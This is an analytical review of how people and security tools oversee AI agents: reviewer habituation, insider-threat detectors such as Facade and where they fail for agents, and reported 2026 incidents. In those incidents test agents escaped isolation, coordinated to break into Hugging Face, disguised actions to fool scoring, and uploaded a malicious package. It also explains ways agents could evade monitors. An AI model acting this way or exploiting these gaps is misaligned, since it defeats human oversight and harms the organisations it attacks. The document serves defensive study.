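Developers also review what an agent has produced, usually as a pull request. They have more time for this than for a permission prompt, and they can see the whole change. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews made over about seven months of 2025 by 400 people on GitHub, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. It compared each person's earliest reviews with their latest.

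| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviewer asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

In the remaining reviews, people commented without deciding either way. The rise of 14.5 percentage points is the difference between the two ends of the trend. Approval rose by less between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%. It rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28%, and stayed the same for the rest.

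To check whether these reviewers had simply become more lenient, Yu and colleagues collected reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects, many by the same reviewers. Approval of human-written code fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. Reviewers who worked with more than one agent also tended to approve each one's code more often over time, by roughly nine points for Codex, Copilot and Devin.

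This rules out general leniency fairly well, but it doesn't show that reviewers became careless. If the agents were getting better at writing code, careful reviewers would approve more of it too, but would have no reason to approve more human-written code. All the main agents in the data received updates during 2025. Yu and colleagues did not directly measure code quality, and they acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if quality had improved.

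They nevertheless favour habituation, mainly because comments fell by 22% and fell most among the reviewers whose approval rose most. They argue that a reviewer whose trust was merely better informed would approve more but inspect just as thoroughly. However, the number of comments depends on how many problems a reviewer finds as well as how hard they look. Better code would therefore produce more approvals and fewer comments with no change in effort.

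If the agents were improving, approval should depend on the date. The study's best argument against this explanation is that approval in its model depended instead on how many reviews a person had already done. But each reviewer's count rises over time, and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews, so the two effects are hard to separate. Reviewers who also assign the agent its work might learn which tasks it does well, in which case the code they receive would improve as they gain experience.

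The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Pull requests probably spent most of that time in a queue. The increase is consistent with reviewers being overloaded, but it is weak evidence of how long anyone spent reading.

### Experienced users interrupt more often

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a more favorable account of how oversight changes with experience. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

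Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That seems plausible, and it means that people who stop approving each action haven't necessarily stopped supervising.

The figures are weaker evidence about safety, because none of the common reasons for interrupting was that an action looked dangerous. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, followed by Claude being slow, hanging or doing too much, at 17%. Users who interrupt for these reasons are paying attention to whether their work is getting done, and a hijacked agent could copy a password file without disturbing that work.

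The rise has other possible explanations, some of which Anthropic gives itself. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more human input. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the growth in automatic approval may come from people changing a setting they never liked. The data also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, five months before publication. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day or more, and these heavy users may have supervised agents differently from the start.

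### Checking without finding the fault

People can stay involved in an agent's work and still miss its faults. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a silent fault but still passed the checks in two. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functionality.

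Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults with usable results (39%). They did some checking beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but examined a risk specific to the task in only 40. They produced evidence that exposed the fault in 35 cases and recognised the fault in 30.

One task was to total a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again, or asking the agent to check its work, might not reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. Participants who missed faults mostly ran tests like the first two and were reassured by the results. They left 43 faults unfixed, and for 34 of these they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. A reviewer's confidence is therefore not much help in deciding which reviews to repeat.

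Some of the results are encouraging. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent faults they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They checked about as often as before but chose better tests. Some of the improvement may have come from practice with this sort of task or from suspicion that the study contained traps.

A visible failure may have had a similar but shorter effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. If it holds up, one correct task is enough to undo the caution that a failure creates.

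Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of AI, whose accounts partly explain this. One described checking at first, then becoming "mindless" once the system was doing well. Another knew they were skipping checks and called it a problem of discipline rather than awareness. A third didn't notice they were skipping checks until an AI cited an article that didn't exist. People evidently choose to check less on some occasions and drift into it on others, so their own explanations are hard to use as evidence of either.

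Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe a fault that checking the results couldn't have caught. They did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on routine research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the flies. The agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

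However, examining the method takes a lot of time. Passi and Singh give the example of a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, about 7,230 words in total, to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Few people would read that much to check one answer, especially if the last fifty answers had been right. Passi and Singh point out that highly reliable agents, like other reliable automation, make it easier to become complacent. Their fieldwork illustrates the problem well, but it comes from one laboratory, so it can't show how common the problem is.

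### Earned trust or habit?

Reviewers may have learned from experience that an agent's mistakes are rare or easy to undo, and reduced their checking to match. Another explanation for these findings is that repetition dulled their attention, as it does with any warning, whether or not the agent's record justified less checking. Yu and colleagues add a third possibility, that a growing backlog pushes people to approve, but overload can contribute to either of the first two.

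Falling care is compatible with both, so it can't decide between them. They do make different predictions about other things.

| What happens | If trust is earned | If it is habituation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The reviewer comes back from a break | Care stays the same | Care recovers |
| The prompts change their appearance | Care stays the same | Care recovers |
| A new, untested model replaces the old one | Care increases | Little changes |
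| A command could do serious damage | The reviewer still stops it | The reviewer often misses it |
| Approval rates rise over several months | Approved work has no more faults than before | Approved work has more faults |

Nobody seems to have run the first three tests on people who review agents. The last test needs a record of what happened to the code afterwards, such as bug fixes or reversals. Yu and colleagues could make their study much stronger by adding one. Researchers could also hold code quality constant by giving the same faulty pull request to people who are new to reviewing an agent's work and people who are experienced at it.

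Anthropic ran something close to the fourth test, and the result supports habituation. After 50 harmless prompts, it is reasonable to expect the next one to be harmless, but not to approve a command that is clearly dangerous. The best counterargument is that reading prompts takes time, so a tester with nothing at stake could reasonably stop reading them. If that happened, the experiment is weaker evidence about people whose own files are at risk.

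Dissanayake and colleagues' results are also slight evidence for habituation, since a visible failure is evidence about an agent's reliability that one correct task shouldn't cancel. The survey by Salerno and colleagues is some evidence against it, because most respondents say they vary their care with the risk. Habituation seems the better explanation for prompts about single commands, which are frequent and look alike, but the question is open for reviews of finished code.

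Earned trust may be nearly as dangerous for security as habit. An agent's good record is evidence about the mistakes it makes when working normally, but much weaker evidence about how it would behave if hijacked. A reviewer could therefore be right to trust the agent's code and still be unprepared for an attack.

### The price of careful review

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, argue that paying people to review AI carefully becomes more expensive as the AI improves. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox, according to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. When errors are rare, reviewers spend nearly all their effort on work that was already correct, so they need a larger reward to make the effort worthwhile.

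Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version. Suppose the AI makes an error with probability p. A reviewer chooses a level of effort e between 0 and 1 and corrects that share of the errors, at a personal cost of e²/2 per task. The employer can't observe effort and pays an amount R for each correct result. Slightly more effort then raises the reviewer's expected pay at a rate of R × p and raises the cost at a rate of e. The reviewer stops where the two are equal:

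e = R × p, so R = e ÷ p

Suppose amounts are in dollars and the employer wants half of the errors corrected, so e is 0.5. That effort costs the reviewer 12.5 cents a task. If the AI errs on 10% of tasks, the employer has to pay $5 for each correct result. The payment rises to $50 at an error rate of 1% and $500 at 0.1%. Nearly all of that money goes to the reviewer for answers that the AI would have got right anyway.

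Yin and colleagues show that under any payment rule that depends only on how accurate the results are, the required payment grows without limit as errors become rarer, though a more sophisticated rule might slow the growth. The proof assumes that payments can't be negative. A large fine for each missed error would provide the same incentive without the expense, but few people would accept a job with such fines.

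The proposed remedy is to plant errors. If the employer makes the AI give a wrong answer on 5% of tasks and pays $10 for each one corrected, the same reviewer again corrects half of all errors. The bonuses cost 25 cents a task, however rarely the AI errs by itself. This works only if the planted errors look like real ones, since a reviewer who can tell them apart can put effort into correcting only the planted ones.

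Most developers and security analysts aren't paid per correct answer, but a similar calculation applies to anyone deciding whether to read a prompt. Suppose reading takes ten seconds of a developer's time, worth 20 cents, and catches half of the dangerous commands. If one prompt in 100,000 is dangerous, reading is worthwhile only when the average damage exceeds $40,000. A developer might reasonably decide not to read prompts because the damage to their own laptop would be far less than that. The employer should judge differently, because customer data may be reachable from that laptop.

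Wharton's article lists some awkward ways for a company to respond, such as delaying better AI, relying on it entirely and accepting the failures, or preferring a less reliable system that keeps people alert. It also suggests a more attractive option, using AI that is predictably good at some tasks and predictably bad at others, so that reviewers know where to look. This should help more with ordinary errors than with deliberate attacks.

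### Losing the skill to review

Incentives and rest can restore only a reviewer's care, and a reviewer also needs to understand the work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that relying on agents erodes this understanding. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails and they have to take over.

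Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment gives a reason to take this seriously. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the trend is what one would expect. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If that is right, people learn to catch an agent's faults by programming rather than by supervising agents.

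It is less certain whether heavy use of agents erodes the skill. Mitchell and colleagues cite research linking sustained AI use to weaker critical thinking and a poorer ability to recognise abnormalities, along with early evidence of lower brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. Salerno and colleagues mention a study by Balepur and colleagues in which students who used coding agents completed more at first but understood the code less well. These findings concern learning and thinking in general. None of the studies followed professional reviewers over several years and measured how many faults they caught, which would be needed to support the argument.

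The risk is probably greatest for people who are still learning to program. An experienced developer who delegates everything may get rusty, as one of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees complained, but had the knowledge to begin with. Mitchell and colleagues point out that newcomers may never acquire it, and recommend that employers rotate reviewers, preserve their skills in the relevant field, and train them to recognise fatigue.

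They also warn of a feedback loop. AI developers commonly train their models on human feedback, which can include users' approvals. If someone approves an action without reading it, the next model could learn from that approval that the action was acceptable.

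## Can insider-threat detection be applied to AI agents?

Employers faced a version of this problem before AI agents existed, because they cannot approve every employee action in advance either. Security teams call harm done with valid access an insider threat, whether it comes from an employee who abuses their access or an outsider who has taken over an employee's account. An agent also has valid access, so a company might monitor it with the tools it already uses for staff. Whether this works depends on how much those tools rely on the insider being a person.

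### How the detection works

Google has used an insider-threat detector called Facade since 2018. Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024) describe it in unusual detail in *Facade*. The detector monitors who opens documents, database tables and internal websites at Google, which has more than 100,000 employees.

Facade profiles each person by their type of job, length of employment and peers, who are the people who share meetings, code reviews, a manager or a cost centre with them. It refreshes the profile daily, so the profile soon reflects a change of team. Facade describes each document or table by the people who have used it before, without looking at its contents. It treats an access as ordinary if the person resembles the resource's usual users.

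Google has too few known insider attacks to train a model on, so Facade learns from normal activity alone. For each real access, the training process creates ten false ones by matching resources with the wrong people, and a neural network learns to tell the real ones from the false. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, this ranks accesses by a quantity called lift:

lift = P(access, given the person's profile) ÷ P(access)

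An access is more suspicious when its lift is lower. Suppose a payroll table accounts for one in 1,000 of all accesses at a company. If it accounts for one in 50 accesses by payroll staff and one in 100,000 by engineers, the lift is 20 for payroll staff and 0.01 for engineers. An access is therefore not suspicious just because few people open the file or because the person has an unusual job.

Two further steps reduce the number of alerts. Facade discards a suspicious access if several people with similar coworkers did something similar at about the same time, since they probably had a shared business reason. It then combines each person's remaining accesses over seven days and ranks people instead of single events. A group of similar accesses counts roughly as one, so a web page that triggers a hundred requests doesn't raise its reader's rank.

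Analysts investigate the people with the highest anomaly scores and add context that the scores leave out, such as a recent resignation. In *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, Angdembay (2026) gives copying confidential files before leaving as an example of misuse, but stresses that an alert is not evidence of misconduct. Guidance from CERT, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, also separates detecting an anomaly from the inquiry that confirms or refutes it.

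### How well it works on people

To test Facade, Google asked 15 employees to spend two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their own work, such as plans for the company's next device. They used their existing access and chose their own methods. If analysts had done ten audits a day and recognised every attacker they audited, Facade would have led them to three or four of the 15. That is 140 audits over the two weeks, or about 40 for each attacker found.

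That is a good result for a company of Google's size. Simpler ways of combining the scores needed budgets many times larger to find as many attackers. But one of the best-documented systems in use still missed at least 11 of 15 people who were deliberately snooping.

*Developing Visualisations to Enhance an Insider Threat Product* (2021) reports on focus groups with a team of three or four analysts whose insider-threat software produced 130,000 alerts in a month. Each analyst would have had to handle 1,500 to 2,000 alerts per working day. Filtering by the software's confidence rating didn't solve the problem, because the analysts doubted that the most anomalous alerts were the most worrying. They said they preferred alerts about breaches of policy.

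Results from real organisations are scarce, and much of the research relies on Carnegie Mellon's CERT dataset of simulated company logs. According to *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025), one popular version covers 17 months of activity by 1,000 fictional employees, 70 of whom are malicious. That is 7% of the workforce, compared with at most 0.015% in Google's exercise.

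Kantchelian and colleagues argue that the simulated employees are also too predictable, because their normal activity is randomly sampled under simple assumptions. Detectors tested on them probably raise fewer false alarms than they would in a real company. Even so, published false alarm rates are often around 1%, which Google would find unusable. *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (Beadles and Cain, 2026) repeats Glasser and Lindauer's warning that such synthetic data is no proxy for real use. The logs are dated 2010 and 2011, and *OrgForge-IT* (2026) points out that they contain no chat threads or pull request descriptions. Researchers can't use these logs to learn how agents change background activity.

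A good score on CERT can also mislead. Angdembay trained a language model on the simulated records of harmless employees and scored each day by how badly the model predicted its record. The records included activity and personal details, such as the employee's place in the organisation and simulated personality. When Angdembay compared insiders' malicious days with their own normal days, the AUROC was 0.684 for the whole record and 0.851 for the activity alone. The personal details added noise because they made part of each score depend on who the employee was. This doesn't show up in the usual evaluation, because over 99% of its comparisons are between different people's days.

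False alarms are common, and a better algorithm only partly addresses the causes. Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026), in *Rising From the Ashes*, note that normal behaviour keeps shifting, so analysts who know the organisation have to keep retuning the models. A model of one company's staff rarely suits another company. An analyst also can't tell a malicious act from an unusual but legitimate one without knowing the person's role, their current task and the data involved.

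A detector can raise fewer false alarms by waiting for several kinds of evidence before it confirms a threat. Kausar, Muallem and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework*, simulated a company with eight malicious insiders. Requiring corroboration cut confirmed false alarms from 33.7 per run to 0.2, though confirmation took longer. The simulation makes this look easier than it is, because the detector drew some of its evidence from the simulated employees' goals and plans, which real employers can't observe.

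Security centres use a related method called risk-based alerting, which adds up the alerts for each user or machine and involves an analyst only when the total exceeds a threshold. Reports of its success have been largely anecdotal, according to *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026).

### The case for treating agents as insiders

Sharad, in *The Insider Threat That Doesn't Sleep*, argues that agents behave much like insiders because they hold credentials and act on their own initiative. Login records show which account acted, and permissions determine whether the action was allowed, but neither shows whether anyone should have expected it. Security teams already have methods for judging whether behavior is expected, so Sharad sees agents as "a new entity type, not a new paradigm". The article promotes training sessions by Splunk, which sells tools for this,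 but the argument is reasonable because a firewall that keeps strangers out is little use against an agent that is already inside.

The comparison with insiders is closest for hijacked agents. Google designed Facade to catch both rogue employees and employees whom an outsider has tricked into opening critical resources. A hijacked agent is much like a tricked employee, since it uses legitimate access for someone else's purposes.

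Sharad also warns that judging agents by human standards may produce many false alarms, while treating them as ordinary automation may hide real anomalies. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) distinguishes agents from human insiders by the source of the risk, which depends on motivation and limited attention in humans but comes from autonomy in agents.

### Where the comparison breaks down

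Profiles work because people's jobs change slowly. Facade detected the simulated attackers almost as well with a model trained a year earlier. An agent, however, may work on payroll in the morning and on a website in the afternoon. If every department uses the same general-purpose agent, its accesses resemble those of the company as a whole. The payroll table then makes up one in 1,000 of the agent's accesses, the same share as for the whole company, so its lift is 1. Every other resource also has a lift of 1, so nothing stands out. An agent with one narrow job does have a regular pattern of access, and a profile of it could be useful.

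Insider-threat detectors also rely on people's idle hours. Beadles and Cain found that most time windows in the CERT logs contain little or no activity, and that their detector caught short attacks mainly because the attacks produced activity in windows that were normally empty. An agent that works through the night under its user's account fills those windows. If the detector treats that activity as normal, an intruder can use the same hours without standing out.

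Defining an agent's peers is a more basic problem. Kantchelian and colleagues say that Facade doesn't apply to AI agents, because it describes people by their meetings, code reviews and managers. They think the training method could be adapted, but how to describe an agent remains an open question. Facade also needs an identifier for each resource, and they have found no good one for shell commands, which coding agents use for much of their work.

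Colleagues also provide informal protection. An employee who wanted to look like a member of another team would have to arrange meetings with its members, who might wonder why. Agents don't have the everyday social contact through which people notice that a colleague has changed. An agent's user is the person most likely to notice a change, but may be busy with something else.

The step that discards shared behaviour could become dangerous with agents. For internal websites and services, it reduced the false alarm rate at the strictest settings more than twentyfold. Kantchelian and colleagues consider it safe because compromising several people is much harder than compromising one. That assumption fails for copies of an agent. If ten employees' agents read the same planted instructions, they may all open the same files at the same time, and the filter would discard this activity as legitimate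 shared work. A company could count all copies of an agent as one actor, but the filter would then remove fewer false alarms.

Agents can also repeat an action often enough to make it look normal. Kantchelian and colleagues tested the effect of repetition by adding copies of the simulated attack to Facade's training data as if they were harmless. With up to four copies, Facade could still find attack events while analysts checked only one event in 100,000. With 256 copies, it did worse than chance. Facade stores at most one access per person and resource every two hours, so an agent running around the clock could leave 256 records of the same access in just over three weeks. The comparison is rough because the test copied a whole attack rather than a single access, but few employees could repeat an access so persistently without attracting attention.

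Analysts interpret an alert about a person by considering motives, such as a resignation or resentment over a missed promotion. Agents have no direct equivalent, but analysts can instead examine the task the agent received and the material it read before acting. In this respect agents may be easier to investigate than people, because the instructions that hijack an agent are usually in writing, and an organisation that keeps the harness's logs may be able to read them.

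Many agents share an account with a person, which causes both missed attacks and false alarms. Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that Facade can't detect a rogue employee who opens sensitive files relevant to their own job, because this looks like everyday work. A hijacked coding agent can also do serious harm without accessing anything unusual, because it normally handles its user's code and credentials. An agent's strange but harmless actions, meanwhile, count against its user. Under risk-based alerting, they could push an employee's total risk score over the threshold even though the employee had done nothing unusual.

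### Behavioural twins

A company can't treat agents separately until it can identify them, and behaviour alone may not be enough to do so. Canale and Soulis divide what a monitor can observe about a program into behaviour, such as its processes and the timing of its connections, and identity, such as its name and the services it contacts. The behavioural twins described earlier differ only in identity, so a detector that ignores identity can't tell them apart.

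Canale and Soulis built three twins by connecting their test agents' scripts to ordinary web services. One agent, for example, was a Python script that kept a connection open to Anthropic's model service and sent commands to a shell. Its twin ran the same script but connected to a public index of Python packages instead.

Canale and Soulis compared four detectors. The simplest looked for the program names of known AI tools. A narrow behavioural rule flagged any interpreter, such as Python, that held an encrypted web connection and had a shell running beneath it. A broad rule applied the same test to every program. Their own tool, Agent Detector, also identified the remote service, using a catalogue of 184 AI service entries. They ran the test set of 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless programs, including the twins, five times on one laptop. The table shows how many agents and harmless programs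 each detector flagged in most of the runs.

| Detector | Agents (of 12) | Twins (of 3) | Other harmless programs (of 6) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known program names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow behavioural rule | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Broad behavioural rule | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The name-based detector missed every synthetic agent because none of them was a known product, though it found the real AI tools on the laptop. Apart from the twins, the behavioural rules raised one false alarm, for npm install, a common command that downloads JavaScript packages. Both rules missed an agent that used a model running on the laptop and one that worked through a browser instead of a shell. Among the laptop's real software, the broad rule correctly flagged Claude Code but wrongly flagged a code editor and the Windows desktop.

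Agent Detector's perfect score overstates its performance. Canale and Soulis had corrected two of its rules after it failed on the same bench. Nearly all the synthetic agents kept their connection and shell open throughout, and the tool scanned them within seconds of their starting, whereas in normal use it scans once an hour. When Canale and Soulis tested an agent that connected only intermittently, the tool found it in 15 of 40 attempts. Some providers share internet addresses with unrelated websites, and the tool could recognise connections to these providers for at most about five minutes after the agent had looked up the address. It also missed an agent that ran for only five seconds, one inside a virtual machine and one that reached its model through an unlisted intermediary. Canale and Soulis say the bench is too small to rank the detectors.

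Even a perfect version of Agent Detector would only help a company find its agents. A hijacked agent normally contacts the same provider under the same name as before, so checking its identity doesn't reveal the hijacking.

An early run of the experiment illustrated this by accident. Agent Detector attributed one of the test programs to the AI coding agent that was running the bench. The attribution was accurate, because the coding agent had started the program, but it did not help judge what the program was for.

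### What provenance records can show

Provenance records show which process changed a file and what started that process. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these records could expose malicious changes to the files where an agent keeps its memory, instructions and settings. Such changes are hard to distinguish from normal activity because agents legitimately update some of these files as they work, and an attacker who controls the agent uses the same program, the same permissions and often the same file.

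Chen and colleagues compared 21 successful attack runs with 21 harmless runs of the same tasks. In all 42, the records correctly showed which file had changed and which agent had changed it, but they didn't distinguish the malicious changes from the harmless ones.

Tracing the change back to a file the agent had read didn't help distinguish attacks from harmless runs either. Tracing was possible in 13 of the 21 pairs, and the records linked the change to such a file in 12 of the 13 attacks and all 13 harmless runs. In the other eight pairs, the material had arrived in a user's message or over the network, so there was no file to trace.

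A larger comparison tested several detectors on 55 attacks and 60 ordinary runs covering coding, research, operations and general assistance. The totals are smaller for detectors that could not judge every run.

| What the detector looks for | Attacks flagged | Ordinary runs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any change to the protected files | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Activity matching fixed rules | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
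| Unfamiliar sequences of system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| Unusual provenance graphs | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 |
| Unusual size or timing of changes, one baseline | 19 of 23 | 10 of 60 |
| The same, with a baseline for each kind of work | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 |

Thirty-two of the ordinary runs included a legitimate change to the agent's files, and the detector in the first row flagged all of them and no other ordinary runs. It detects changes reliably but cannot recognise an attack. The detector for unusual provenance graphs flagged 85% of the attacks it could assess, but also 74% of the ordinary runs.

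The baseline in the last row is the nearest equivalent to comparing an employee with peers in the same job. It reduced false alarms by only three runs, and the 60 ordinary runs came from just 20 scenarios, so the improvement could easily be due to chance. Both baselines could also produce a verdict on fewer than half of the attacks.

These results concern files that agents are allowed to change. Provenance would be much more informative if an agent changed a file it wasn't allowed to, because knowing the actor and the file would be enough to show that the change was unauthorized. Provenance records are also valuable during an investigation. If an employee denies running a suspicious command, investigators can use the records to establish whether an agent ran it and which files to restore, but not whether the agent was doing what its user wanted.

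### What survives of the insider model

Facade's most useful idea, which can also apply to AI agents, is to score an action by whether the particular actor is likely to have a reason for it. Facade can't observe that reason directly, so it uses the actor's role and colleagues as evidence. With an agent, a company can often use the assigned task instead. The monitor that Abbasi and colleagues found to generalise best did this by judging each action against the user's request. It still raised many false alarms, but it didn't need agents to have stable habits or a peer group.

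Combining weak evidence about one actor should also work for agents, provided the logs separate an agent from its user and link copies of the same agent. If the logs do not separate agent from user, the totals mix two actors and may conceal what either of them did. Policy alerts, which the analysts preferred, are the easiest to apply to agents, because a rule about who may open the payroll table does not require a history of normal behavior.

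The distinction between an alert and an inquiry matters more with AI agents. A company can suspend an agent on weak evidence without accusing anyone, and can examine its instructions more freely than an employee's private messages. But if the agent used an employee's account, investigators have to establish whether the agent or the employee acted before treating the employee as a suspect.

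## How were recent agent incidents noticed?

In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Because these are real cases with dates, we can ask what first revealed each one, who noticed it, and whether routine agent activity helped to hide it. We can also distinguish two delays: the detection delay, from the harmful act until the organisation recognises it, and the disclosure delay, from then until the organisation tells the people affected or the public.

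### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack software, with the usual safeguards turned off. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but they got around both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

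Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion into its systems. Its anomaly detection uses a language model to separate real signals from what the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) calls "the daily noise", and a combination of signals exposed the attack. This was only a partial success. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), a summary of the case, reports that the system misclassified the attack's severity and didn't alert the staff on call, which delayed the company's response. The agents had spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

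OpenAI took longer, although its staff had seen signs of trouble since May. The dates come from OpenAI's August technical report.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Around 26 May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI reports no response |
| 27 June | An alert about network scanning, which responders traced to a security test and its message board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
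| 5 July | An outage, then evidence that agents had taken control of a shared service | Staff rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity involving identities and access | Staff began stopping the tests within six hours |

The alert on 19 July came from a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, which according to OpenAI played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating it, OpenAI staff found login credentials for Hugging Face and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of them after its own break-in. The companies then realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI made the connection partly by luck on 20 July, nine days after the break-in at Hugging Face began and 23 days after the alert in June. It told the public the next day.

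Most of this timeline is OpenAI's own account. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) supports the main point, citing people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was over. But METR didn't check how OpenAI had detected or investigated the incident. Redwood Research, whose researcher worked on METR's inquiry, explains that the agreement with OpenAI limited the inquiry to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration.

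Routine activity probably helped to hide the agents from OpenAI. They left their messages in a service they were supposed to use to install software, and many of them initially shared one set of credentials, so neither contact with the service nor the account name would have looked odd. The tests also involved tens of thousands of agents assigned to attack software, so network scanning had an innocent explanation.

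Deliberate concealment from staff seems to have mattered less. METR found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. They were trying to fool the software that scored the test, and OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to mislead human reviewers.

Hugging Face faced a different problem because the agents were outsiders, not part of its normal activity. It recovered about 17,600 of their actions, most of which led nowhere, so much of the noise came from the attack itself. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company as saying that such agents increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret".

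OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of the reasoning that models write out as they work. Before the incident, this monitoring concentrated on internal coding rather than research tests. OpenAI says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but it is easier to design a monitor for an attack one has already studied. An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it, and in June they let the test continue. Under a new rule that addresses this more directly, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

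### Anthropic's search of old transcripts

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that he didn't understand why leading AI companies weren't analysing their agents' logs, which "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring". Anthropic had begun analysing its agents' logs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet.

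By the next day, staff had found three cases in which a Claude model had gained access to a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic contacted the organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the access.

Anthropic had missed the cases because its staff believed the tests ran in a simulation with no internet access. The models' instructions described the same setup. An outside company had built the tests, and a misunderstanding with Anthropic left some machines connected to the internet. Anthropic says that checking the connections beforehand, or monitoring the logs in real time, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

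Routine activity may have contributed here too. Each model's task was to break into a fictional target, so a baseline built from earlier runs would have been full of attacks. The commands in the harmful runs could have looked normal for such a test, but their targets were real, and an analyst would have had to check where the connections went to notice this.

In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. PyPI's security systems detected the package and removed it after about an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it. Anthropic learned only much later, from the review, that its own model was responsible.

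The review also missed a fourth case, from January. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts so that it could disclose quickly, and the agent overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff found these tests in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The wider search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

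Such events can be very rare. The first three cases involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. All four involved seven runs, so only about one in 1.3 million of the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed belonged to a known case. The first pass searched for internet access rather than harm, so the rest weren't false alarms in the usual sense, but people could never have read them all. These rates come from unusual tests, and nobody knows whether ordinary agents cause serious incidents more or less often.

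Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three cases it had studied in depth. Monitors that block actions as they happen did well. But a monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI case, because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. OpenAI's new system also relies partly on what models write about their own actions, which is a reason for some caution about the company's prediction.

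### Slow disclosure

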